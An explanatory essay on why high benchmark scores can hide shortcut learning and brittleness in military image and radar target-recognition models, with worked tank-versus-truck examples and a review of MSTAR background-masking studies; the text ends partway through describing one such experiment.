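# How high benchmark accuracy can hide brittleness in military AI, and how to find it before deployment

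## What a benchmark score measures

Armed forces use machine-learning models to find and identify vehicles, ships and missile launchers in drone, satellite and radar images. Before a model is fielded, it is tested on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test examples with a scoring rule. The result is usually a single figure, such as 97 percent of vehicles identified correctly. Even a correct figure can be a poor guide to how the model will perform in the field, because the test images may contain the same accidental clues as the training images. Where those clues are missing or misleading, accuracy can drop sharply. Engineers call a model with this weakness brittle.

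### Training, validation and test

Suppose a contractor must build a classifier that tells tanks from trucks, an invented case that resembles an old anecdote about a tank detector. Its camera crew takes 5,000 pictures of tanks at a desert proving ground, the only place it can get near them, and 5,000 pictures of trucks at a depot in green countryside. Someone then labels each picture correctly.

The classifier begins as a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A vision model can have hundreds of millions of them. During training, a learning algorithm runs each picture through the formula, compares the output with the correct answer given by the picture's label, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Learning from labeled examples in this way is called supervised learning, and the examples make up the training set.

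Good performance on the training set proves little, since a model with enough parameters can memorize it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), in a report on how the Pentagon should evaluate such models, therefore separates three uses of data. The developer trains on most of the pictures but holds back some, typically 10 to 20 percent, as validation data for choosing between versions of the model, such as those with more or fewer layers. (In cross-validation, a common variant, the developer divides the pictures into several portions, trains on all but one, checks the result on that one, and repeats until each portion has been left out once.) But a developer who picks the version that does best on the validation data has fitted the choice to those data, so the accuracy measured on them is also likely to be too high. The final measurement needs a test set that played no part in the training or the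 choice of version.

The test set usually comes from the same collection of data as the training set. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls it common practice to set aside 10 to 30 percent of the training data for testing, and tells testers to verify that the portions are statistically similar. Our contractor might randomly set aside 2,000 of its 10,000 pictures. If the finished model labels 1,940 of those correctly, its accuracy is 97 percent.

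Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it can mislead when events are rare. The guidebook's example is a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999 percent accurate but useless. Testers therefore add precision (of the pictures the model labeled "tank", how many showed one) and recall (of the tanks in the pictures, how many the model found), or the F1 score, which combines the two and reaches 1 for a perfect model. None of these measures shows whether a model relies on accidental clues, because all of them count right and wrong answers on the same pictures. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI (trials of the whole system by typical users under realistic conditions), defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions "over a specific dataset", so the score depends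 heavily on which dataset testers use.

Shuffling and splitting one collection produces a same-collection test, in which the test examples come from the same places and conditions as the training examples and were collected by the same methods. The test set is then a fair sample of whatever the training set sampled, so the 97 percent is a sound estimate of how often the model would be right on further pictures that the same crew took at the same two sites. It doesn't estimate how often the model would be right in a war, unless wartime conditions resemble those at the proving ground and the depot.

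### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and brittleness

In the contractor's pictures, tanks appear on sand and trucks appear on grass. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the correct label that holds in the collected data but not reliably in the world. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes two origins. Some spurious correlations exist in the world. Tanks leave the road more often than trucks do, so even a perfect sample of all vehicles would show more tanks on rough ground. Others come from how people gathered the data. Tanks were linked with sand because the crew had access to only one proving ground, and pictures from a second crew in another country would break that link. Better data collection can remove the second kind, but the first will appear in any representative sample, so the developer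 has to balance the pictures deliberately.

Researchers do not quite agree on the definition. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require that the spurious attribute be "non-predictive" of the label, with the same background turning up alongside more than one class. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that a spurious correlation can be perfect, and the tank pictures bear this out, since every tank stands on sand and no truck does. A more recent paper, *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), ties the definition to use. It splits the input into a core feature (here the hull) and a second feature (the ground), and counts the second as spurious if two conditions hold:

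- in training, P(label | hull, ground) ≠ P(label | hull), so the ground adds information that the hull lacks;
- in deployment, P(label | hull, ground) = P(label | hull), so it adds none.

Taken literally, this definition excludes a collection in which the hull is enough to determine the label in every picture, because the ground then adds no information. The exception is probably small, since real pictures are blurred and real vehicles are partly hidden. The definition is useful because it treats a feature as spurious relative to a purpose. If the system only ever watched the proving ground and the depot, sand would be a good clue.

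A shortcut is a spurious correlation in the data that a model has learned to rely on. Not every spurious correlation becomes a shortcut, and a classifier could in principle learn hulls from the contractor's pictures. But the pictures are labeled only "tank" or "truck", and nothing in those labels favors the hull over the sand. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates the effect with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with that layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like.

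Shortcuts differ from overfitting, the memorizing described above, though the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model fails on test data from the same collection as its training data. A model that relies on a shortcut, as Geirhos and colleagues define it, passes that test and fails only on data gathered differently. Validation data and a held-back test set, the standard precautions against overfitting, therefore don't protect against shortcuts.

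Developers should expect a fielded system to receive data gathered differently from their own. A distribution shift is any difference between the data used in development and testing and the data the model receives in use, such as a forest setting, winter weather or a new camera. A change of landscape may have little effect on a model that identifies vehicles by the hull. A model that relies on the sand will do worst on conflict cases, in which the shortcut points to the wrong label, such as a tank on grass or a truck on sand. (Ye and colleagues call these "bias-conflicting samples".) Two kinds of vehicle and two kinds of ground make four groups, and a careful tester would most want to know the model's accuracy on the worst of them. Nobody can calculate that accuracy here, because the contractor has pictures from only two groups and its test set contains no conflict cases.

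Brittleness is a sharp loss of accuracy when conditions change in ways that should not matter, or that the buyer expected the system to handle. The Department of Defense guidebook defines it more narrowly, as sensitivity to small changes in the input, which fits a few altered pixels better than a new landscape. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, uses the broader sense in a 2020 report quoted in the Defense One news story *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. She writes that a brittle algorithm "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". Shortcuts are one cause of brittleness, but not the only one. A classifier that had learned to recognize hulls, but only from the side, might still fail from overhead, because a hull looks different from above. Poor results in the field alone don't show whether a classifier relied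 on a shortcut or learned hulls from only one angle, and the two problems need different repairs.

Militaries have few pictures of enemy equipment. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* explains that the pictures they do have often come in bulk from one type of sensor and one vantage point, such as a satellite or drone overhead. With so few sources, anything else the pictures of one target share, such as the season, the landscape or a particular sensor's noise, can easily correlate with the label.

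### Three faults that inflate or blur a score

When a system with a high score disappoints, people tend to blame "bad test data", which can mean at least three things.

One is leakage, in which test examples, or information about them, reach the model during training. If the contractor's crew had shot video and shuffled the individual frames, near-identical views of the same tank would have landed in both the training and test sets. Leakage can also happen gradually, when a developer sees the test score, adjusts the model and tests again. MIT Lincoln Laboratory advises evaluators to treat any test set used this way as training data. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields, and by May 2024 the project's web page listed 648 papers in 30 fields.

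A test set can also be too small. Chance alone can easily move a 97 percent score by about three points either way with 100 test pictures, but by less than one point with 2,000. This error doesn't systematically raise or lower the score, and using more pictures reduces it.

A test set can also share a spurious correlation with the training set. Keeping the two sets separate does not help, because the same clue appears in both even if no picture does. Another 20,000 pictures from the same two sites would only narrow the margin of error around the same misleading score. This is the fault that matters for what follows, and the usual checks can even make it look like a strength. If a tester checked whether the contractor's two portions were statistically similar, as the guidebook advises, they would pass, because half the pictures in each contain sand. The guidebook also warns that too much similarity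 can make an evaluation inapplicable to new conditions, and that a poorly trained system may appear effective if the test data are unrealistic too.

The clearest example of measuring all three faults on one benchmark comes from fake-news detection. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular training collection that pairs 21,417 genuine Reuters articles with 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma found leakage, with 19.4 percent of the test articles also appearing word for word in the training set after an ordinary random split. But removing the duplicates and the Reuters name lowered F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The test set was also large enough to give a precise score. On its 7,766 articles, the best of the simple models scored 0.9905, with a 95 percent interval from 0.988 to 0.993. On a separate benchmark of political statements, however,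 the models were barely better than chance at ranking false statements above true ones (0.54 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance), and none beat always giving the more common answer.

Verma calls that last test decisive, which seems a little strong. The statements average 18 words and the articles 415, so sheer brevity may explain part of the collapse. The evidence from inside the collection is more telling. A model that saw only each article's subject heading, and none of its text, scored a perfect 1.000, since the two classes never share a heading. Without the headings, the strongest clues were matters of house style, such as Reuters's habit of naming the weekday. Even testing on later articles than those in the training set cost almost nothing, because the publishers' styles had not changed. (Verma files the headings and the Reuters name under "leakage" as well. In the terms used here they are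 shared correlations, since any random split would put them on both sides.)

Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, found a cruder clue in a collection of Urdu news, where the fake articles averaged 117 words and the real ones 35. A model trained on four-fifths of the collection reached an F1 of 0.929 on the remaining fifth. In a second collection, where fake and real articles were both about 165 words long, the same model labeled 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake, although half were real. The second collection also has more cricket and film coverage, so length may not be the only cause, but a rule that labels long articles fake would produce almost exactly this result.

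### Who reports, who checks and who decides

A report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory distinguishes three roles. The developer, often a defense contractor or a government laboratory, builds the model and reports a score. The evaluator, usually a government team or an independent body, checks the score on data that the developer has not seen. The operator, typically a service member in the field, uses the system and bears the consequences if the score was misleading. According to the report, developers want a model that works, but they also have a very strong motive to meet whatever criteria the evaluator sets. The laboratory also asks evaluators to tell operators the conditions under which they tested the model, which a percentage alone does not convey.

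The program manager, who sits between the evaluator and the operator, runs the purchase and accepts or rejects the system. On larger programs, a more senior official, the milestone decision authority, formally approves the move to the next stage. Program managers rarely see the pictures. In the tank case, a program manager would see 97 percent from the developer and perhaps the same score from an evaluator with a sealed test set. If the sealed pictures came from the same proving ground and depot, the matching scores would rule out little besides cheating.

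The Department of Defense manual requires an independent test set that testers withhold from the developer. The set must share no examples with the developer's data and must include some that are unlike them. To check this, the evaluator has to know what the developer trained on, which is harder because the two work in separate organizations. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) gives this separation as a reason why many test methods from AI research do not suit defense purchases. The manual makes the program manager responsible for securing the testers' access to the training data and the records that describe them. Without those records, an evaluator has no ready way to learn, for example, that every tank in the training data stood on the same sand.

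## Why a test cannot expose a correlation it shares with the training data

The contractor's tank pictures are an extreme case, because none of them shows a tank on grass. In most collections an accidental clue usually holds but has exceptions, so a few conflict cases end up in both the training set and the test set. These cases generally don't reveal the shortcut, because they are too rare to change the average accuracy much.

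### Splitting the score in two

Call a picture aligned if the ground points to the correct label, as with a tank on sand or a truck on grass. Every other picture is a conflict case. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two groups:

accuracy = (share of aligned cases × accuracy on them) + (share of conflict cases × accuracy on them)

Suppose a classifier gets 99 percent of aligned cases right and 20 percent of conflict cases. If 95 percent of the test pictures are aligned, it scores 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.9505, or about 95 percent. In a region where only half the pictures are aligned, it scores 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.595, or about 60 percent. Its accuracy on each group is the same in both places, so the drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of pictures.

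The formula also implies that when conflict cases make up 5 percent of the test, they can change the score by at most five points. A rival classifier that was right on 99 percent of both groups would score only four points higher on this test, but almost 40 points higher in the region with an even mix. If the test contains no conflict cases, as in the contractor's first collection, the second term is zero and the score stays at 99 percent however badly the classifier would do on them.

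For this reason, researchers who study shortcuts report accuracy on the worst group alongside the average. *SAGE* (2026), which compares training methods on a collection of celebrity portraits, lists one model with 88.0 percent average accuracy and 40.6 percent worst-group accuracy. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, measuring reliance on a shortcut as the worst group's error minus the average error. Its agent learned to choose between a web search and a Python interpreter. During training, a tag accompanied the factual questions, which usually needed a search. When the researchers attached that tag to a math question, the agent searched the web, although the question needed code.

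### When the best possible predictor follows the background

Even a well-trained model can rely on the ground, as a second invented example shows.

Suppose the crew takes more pictures, half of tanks and half of trucks. This time 95 percent of the tanks stand on sand and 95 percent of the trucks stand on grass. The pictures are blurred, so the outline of the hull indicates the right vehicle only 75 percent of the time. Suppose also that the ground and the outline are independent given the label, so among tanks, and likewise among trucks, the outline is right equally often on sand and on grass.

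The best predictor weighs both pieces of evidence by their odds. A tank-like hull appears in 75 percent of tank pictures and 25 percent of truck pictures, so it multiplies the odds of "tank" by 3. Sand appears in 95 percent of tank pictures and 5 percent of truck pictures, so it multiplies them by 19. Because the two are independent given the label, the factors multiply, or equivalently their logarithms add. Tanks and trucks are equally common, so the starting odds are even and contribute nothing:

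log-odds of "tank" = ±1.10 (hull) ± 2.94 (ground)

Each sign is plus if that feature points to a tank and minus if it points to a truck. Since 2.94 is larger than 1.10, the ground always determines the sign of the total, and the hull can only raise or lower the confidence. When hull and ground agree, the odds are 3 × 19 = 57 to 1, a confidence of 98.3 percent. When they disagree, the odds are 19 to 3 in favor of the vehicle the ground indicates, a confidence of 86.4 percent.

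The predictor therefore gives the label that the ground indicates in every picture, and that label is correct 95 percent of the time. No rule based on these two features can do better on these data. A rule that used only the hull would score 75 percent.

Its average confidence is also 95 percent. Hull and ground agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5 percent of pictures, and they disagree in the other 27.5 percent. The average is therefore 0.725 × 98.3 + 0.275 × 86.4, or 95 percent.

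Suppose the army fields the system where three-quarters of the tanks stand on grass and three-quarters of the trucks on sand. The ground now matches the label in only 25 percent of pictures, while the hull is as informative as before. The predictor still follows the ground, so its accuracy is 25 percent. Hull and ground agree in 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5 percent of pictures, so the predictor's average confidence is 0.375 × 98.3 + 0.625 × 86.4, or about 91 percent.

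| | Share of pictures, test | Share of pictures, in use | Confidence | Correct, test | Correct, in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull and ground agree | 72.5% | 37.5% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 50% |
| Hull and ground disagree | 27.5% | 62.5% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 10% |
| All pictures | 100% | 100% | 95% in test, 91% in use | 95% | 25% |

The same calculation gives the figures for use. The two agree in 37.5 percent of pictures, and both are right in half of those (0.75 × 0.25 = 18.75 percent of all pictures). They disagree in the other 62.5 percent, and the ground is right in only a tenth of those (0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25 percent of all pictures).

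An accidental clue may be more reliable than the object itself. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) cites a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, in which case the most accurate predictor on those pictures had to use the ink. In practice, the model would examine the skin before any doctor had marked it.

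Machine-learning researchers have built almost the same problem as the tank example and trained networks on it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The researchers flipped a random quarter of the labels, so that the digit's shape matches the label 75 percent of the time. They then colored each digit red or green. As *Fishr* (2021) sets out the numbers, the color matches the label 90 percent of the time in one training collection and 80 percent in the other, but only 10 percent of the time in the final test. (*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) strips the task down to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for its color, which is the form of the tank example too.)

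A network that ignored color could score 75 percent everywhere, while one that always followed it would score 10 percent in the final test. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that standard training and various methods designed to help models cope with new settings scored no more than 10.5 percent on that test, close to the result expected from following color.

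A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varies how often color matches the label in the training data. As the share of matching examples rose from 50 to 98 percent, training accuracy climbed toward 99 percent, and accuracy with the color reversed fell to 14 percent, far worse than a coin toss. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85 percent throughout. A model that used only color would have scored 2 percent with the color reversed, so the trained model probably still made some use of shape.

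### Test size, model choice and calibration

A larger test set of the same kind would only narrow the margin of error around the test accuracy of 95 percent, while accuracy in use is 25 percent. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tells evaluators that reducing such a bias takes more varied samples. Nobody knows in advance whether the bias makes the test result too high or too low.

More training data of the same kind doesn't help either. The calculation above used the exact probabilities, which a learner could work out from unlimited data, and it still favored the ground. Geirhos and colleagues argue that in practice, too, making a dataset larger rarely removes its shortcuts.

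Choosing between models by their test scores makes the problem worse. If a predictor that follows the ground scores 95 percent on the test and one that uses only the hull scores 75, an ordinary competition will be won by the first. In use, the first will score 25 percent, while the second would still score 75. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes a method that looks for features whose link to the label stays the same across several training collections. On Colored MNIST, the method did worse than standard training on the training collections but better when the link between color and label reversed, so a developer who went by the first result would have rejected it.

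*SAGE* lists two results on the celebrity photographs for Just Train Twice, a method that trains a model, gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong, and trains again. Average accuracy was 88.0 percent in both, so someone comparing only the averages would have no reason to prefer either. But worst-group accuracy was 81.1 percent when the validation data recorded which group each picture belonged to, and 40.6 percent when it did not.

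Program managers may also be reassured that a model is calibrated, which means that its stated confidence matches its record. Of all the answers a calibrated model gives with 90 percent confidence, 90 percent are right. The tank predictor is perfectly calibrated on the test, as the table shows. Its answers at 98.3 percent confidence are right 98.3 percent of the time, and those at 86.4 percent are right 86.4 percent of the time. In the field, those same answers are right 50 and 10 percent of the time, respectively. The confidence reflects how often sand meant "tank" where the crew took the pictures, and it can't adjust when that changes.

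This undermines the common safeguard of showing the operator only the answers above some level of confidence. On the test data, a 90 percent cutoff would let through 72.5 percent of the answers, nearly all of them right. In the field it would let through 37.5 percent, and half of those would be wrong. Monitoring the average confidence wouldn't help much, since it falls only from 95 to 91 percent while accuracy falls by 70 points.

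### Why networks take the easy cue

In the blurred pictures, the ground was better evidence than the hull. Often the hull is better, and in a sharp picture it may identify the vehicle almost perfectly. Networks frequently learn the shortcut anyway, more because of how they learn than because of which feature is more accurate.

Standard training reduces the average error over all the examples. Ye and colleagues point out that this calculation doesn't refer to the accidental clue, so if the clue goes with the label and is easier to learn than the object itself, the model will prioritize it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) identifies ease of learning as common to the various definitions of a shortcut. Sand is easy to learn because it is a color and a texture that fills much of the picture, whereas a hull is an arrangement of edges that looks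 different from every side.

Which patterns are easy to learn depends on the learner as well as the data. Geirhos and colleagues name four factors: the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function (the formula that scores its errors) and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts its parameters). With the usual loss function, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works, and the usual optimizers favor simple functions. In the small network that told stars from moons by their position, every unit received the whole image. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have used position this way. It could still have told them apart by counting white pixels, because the stars were also larger than the moons. Convolutional networks are also known to rely heavily on surface texture, and may label a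 picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant".

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that this preference can prevail even when the true feature always predicts the label correctly. They studied a small two-layer network whose input is a long string of plus and minus ones. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries are the same or different. Neither entry predicts the label on its own, which makes the rule fairly hard to learn. The third entry is the shortcut, which matches the label in most examples. The rest are noise.

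Early in training, both features grow at a similar rate, but the shortcut has a large head start because a single input that matches the label produces a clear error signal from the beginning. The network soon relies entirely on the shortcut. It then gets the aligned examples right by a wide margin, so they generate almost no error signal. Only the conflict cases can still push the network toward the true rule, and there are too few of them. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100 percent on aligned cases and zero on conflict cases, even when there is enough data for the network to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

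The proof requires the share of conflict cases to approach zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar also ran simulations with 100 inputs. With 10 percent conflict cases, the true rule remained suppressed. When conflict cases were common enough, the network eventually learned the true rule and classified both groups perfectly, although some of its units still tracked the shortcut. These percentages come from a two-layer network trained on artificial data, so they should not guide data collection for modern vision models. The mechanism seems likely to carry over, though, because it requires little more than one feature being simpler than another and correct answers producing a weak signal.

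Regularization, a penalty on large parameters that developers commonly use to curb overfitting, can make a model more likely to rely on spurious features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) shows this theoretically for linear models, in a setting where the correct output depends only on the true features and the spurious ones are only correlated with them. Plain linear regression learns no reliance on the spurious features in this setting. Regularized regression learns some, because splitting the weight between two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than placing it all on one.

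Even a conflict case that the model gets right in training is weak evidence that it has learned the true rule. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) found that a fully trained model handles aligned examples by one shared rule but fits conflict cases individually, much as if it had memorized them. Applying the same small alteration to every input flipped the model's answers far more often on conflict cases than on aligned examples. On Waterbirds, a dataset where the background usually matches the type of bird, such a model had a worst-group accuracy of only 57.3 percent.

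The shortcut is also spread across a network's layers, so an engineer cannot remove it by cutting out one part. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and on clean data, and traced the loss of accuracy layer by layer. The early layers contributed to the loss mostly by picking up the spurious feature, and the later layers mostly by losing the true one.

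### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues observed that two models trained in the same way often fail in different ways, which should not happen if the data favored the shortcut in every case. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-back data from the same collection. Training on the contractor's first collection is underspecified, because a model that used the hull and a model that used the sand could both score 97 percent on it. Which one the contractor gets may depend on chance differences in training.

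The paper's simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, early infections grow at a rate that depends on how easily the disease spreads and how long people stay infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate the growth rate, but not the two quantities separately. Many pairs of values fit the early data equally well, yet they can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

To see whether the same thing happens in image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of everyday photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. They performed almost identically on the ordinary test, with a mean accuracy of 75.9 percent and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same test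 images, the mean was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict how well it would handle the pixelated images. Copies of a larger model, first trained on some 300 million other images, were more accurate throughout, but their accuracy also varied much more on some altered images than on the ordinary test.

The spread between the copies of ResNet-50 was small compared with the accuracy they all lost on pixelated images. The average loss was about 56 points, and a luckier seed would have recovered only a few of them. Most of the loss came from something the copies had in common, and underspecification explains only the differences between them.

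A medical experiment in the same paper more closely resembles the situation of a military buyer with a new sensor. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training. Two of the copies were calibrated almost identically on images from the four camera types used in training, but their calibration differed markedly on images from a fifth type that was not used in training.

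A program manager can apply a test result only to the copy of the model that the evaluator tested. If the contractor later retrains the model with the same code and data, it may behave differently in the field even if its benchmark score is unchanged.

### When the argument fails

Relying on the clue is not a problem if the clue is stable. In the second tank example, a model that classifies by the ground is more accurate than one that classifies by the hull as long as the ground matches the label more than 75 percent of the time in use. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes settings with stable correlations as ideal for machine learning, because a model can use every correlation in its training data and still do well elsewhere. A coast guard that classified ships in one harbor with one fixed camera might have such a setting. Armies seldom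 do, and an enemy who learned that a system relied on sand could park its tanks on grass.

Whether the best predictor follows the background also depends on how strong the evidence from the hull is. Three independent views of the hull, each 75 percent reliable, would give a combined log-odds of 3.30 when they agreed, which exceeds the ground's 2.94. Sharper pictures or a second sensor can therefore remove the shortcut's advantage, though a network may still learn the shortcut first because it is easier.

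A test from the same collection can expose the shortcut if it contains enough conflict cases and the tester scores them separately. If 5 percent of 2,000 pictures are conflict cases, there are 100 of them. If the classifier gets only 20 of those right, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so something is clearly wrong. The overall score is far less sensitive. In the second tank example, conflict cases would have to make up more than 25 percent of the test before the hull-only model outscored the model that relies on the ground. To score the groups separately, someone must also have thought of the ground as a possible clue and recorded it for each picture.

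Giving more weight to conflict cases in the training set can also help. When Kumar used the fragile examples to rebalance the training of the Waterbirds model, its worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3 to 80.8 percent. Rebalancing with the true group labels reached 85.8 percent. Neither approach could work on the contractor's first collection, which has no conflict cases.

Testing at a new site is not enough by itself. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) showed that a change of data reveals reliance on a spurious feature only if it alters the feature's correlation with the label in a way that lowers the accuracy of a model relying on it. When they audited leading benchmarks built from shifted data, most appeared not to meet this requirement, which may be part of the reason that accuracy on one benchmark so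 often predicts accuracy elsewhere. If the contractor's evaluator photographed tanks at a second desert range and trucks at a second green depot, every picture would be new, but a classifier that had learned only to tell sand from grass could still pass.

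## Experiments that remove the vehicle from radar images

Researchers can test whether an image's background gives away the label by erasing the vehicle and measuring how often a classifier still names it correctly. They have done this with radar images of military vehicles since the mid-2000s. Their results provide the best-documented military example of a benchmark whose training and test images share an accidental clue.

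### Radar images and the MSTAR benchmark

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from microwave echoes instead of light. An aircraft or satellite sends pulses from many points along its path, and a computer combines the echoes into an image as sharp as one from a much longer antenna. Radar works at long range, at night and through cloud, which Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, consider a decisive advantage in military operations.

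A radar image of a vehicle has three parts. The vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, where metal surfaces and corners reflect the beam back. It casts a dark shadow behind it, where the beam could not reach. The rest is clutter, meaning echoes from the surrounding ground and plants. People find it hard to tell vehicle types apart in these images. An analyst may need months of training and years of practice, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026). A reviewer would probably notice all the sand in the tank contractor's photographs, but few people could spot a telltale patch of grass in a radar image.

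The standard public benchmark is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the Pentagon research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratories produced in 1995 and 1996. Its usual version covers ten types of vehicle: two tanks (the T-62 and T-72), four lighter armored vehicles (the BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Developers train on images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17° and test on images taken at 15°. Deep networks now score about 99 percent. More than half of all studies of SAR target recognition still use MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

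The test is easier than it sounds because the same 14 individual vehicles appear in both the training and test sets. The image counts that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list add up to 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images, and eight of the ten vehicle types are represented by a single vehicle. A network can therefore pass by recognizing those 14 vehicles from an angle two degrees lower than in training.

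A model can also pass the test by recognizing the ground. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) points out that the crews often imaged every vehicle of a type against the same background. The sites were all flat grassland, but differences in the grass's height, density and moisture affect how strongly the ground reflects radar, according to Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*. They found that each type of vehicle had its own typical ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness, and that this ratio was nearly the same in the training and test images. The texture of the ground clutter also differed between types.

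Some of the differences may come from how the data was collected and processed. According to the MSTAR file headers, some vehicles were imaged at Redstone Arsenal in 1995 and others at Eglin Air Force Base in 1996. Ramirez and colleagues trained a vision-language model on images from both sites, and its best version scored 98 percent. Most of its errors involved the BMP-2 and the BTR-70. Both came from Redstone, and they were the only two types whose images the researchers had to make themselves with a conversion tool. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the model had learned traces of the image compression or some other peculiarity of the site, which could help it narrow down the vehicle type.

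### Early warnings and the first masking tests

Even before deep learning, Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using background clutter that was identical in the training and test images. They cautioned against extrapolating such scores to real conditions (recounted in Shaya, 2026, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*). In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it identified the correct vehicle more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

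Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf listed the correlated backgrounds among MSTAR's major flaws, but noted that it remained the standard benchmark. Some researchers had tried to solve the background problem by cropping the images tightly around the vehicle, but they used different crop sizes, and many crops still contained some ground.

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2021), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested a network trained on whole images. It scored 98 percent on the intact MSTAR test images. They then blacked out the vehicle, the shadow or the clutter (the surrounding grass) in the test images, without retraining the network. Accuracy fell to 65 percent without the shadow, 33 percent without the clutter and 27 percent without the vehicle, so removing the grass reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the vehicle.

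These averages hide large differences between vehicles. With the vehicle blacked out, the network still identified 88 percent of the BRDM-2 images and 97 percent of the ZIL-131 truck images, but none of the T-72 images. With only the vehicle visible, it identified 99 percent of the images of the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun. The truck's high score may not show that the network recognized it from the rest of the image. Belloni and colleagues mention that the network might choose the truck whenever it was uncertain, in which case it would label nearly every truck image correctly even if the image were blank.

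There are two more reasons for caution. First, some radar echoes bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return, and these can appear in the area that researchers label clutter. A network that used them would be using real information about the vehicle's shape. Second, blacking out part of an image produces a picture unlike anything in the training set, which may account for some of the fall to 33 percent. Shadows are already dark, which could explain why blacking them out lowered accuracy less.

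### Training a network on the background alone

Shaya dealt with the problem of strange inputs by training a new network for each kind of masked image. The training and test images then had the same black areas, so the mask itself was nothing new at test time. Most of the experiments used ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image-recognition network that had first learned from ordinary photographs. Shaya compared four inputs:

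- the whole image;
- the background only, with a black square over the vehicle;
- the target only, with everything outside such a square blacked out;
- the mask position only, a map of where the square was, with no radar image at all.

The square was the same size for every vehicle in a dataset, so its size couldn't reveal whether it covered a small car or a long truck. Its position might still have revealed the type of vehicle, because the vehicles in one of the two datasets are off-center. If trucks tended to stand near the left edge, for example, a network could learn to classify vehicles by the square's position. The mask-position input measures how much a network can gain this way. Shaya ran every experiment with three random seeds to check that the differences did not depend on a lucky training run.

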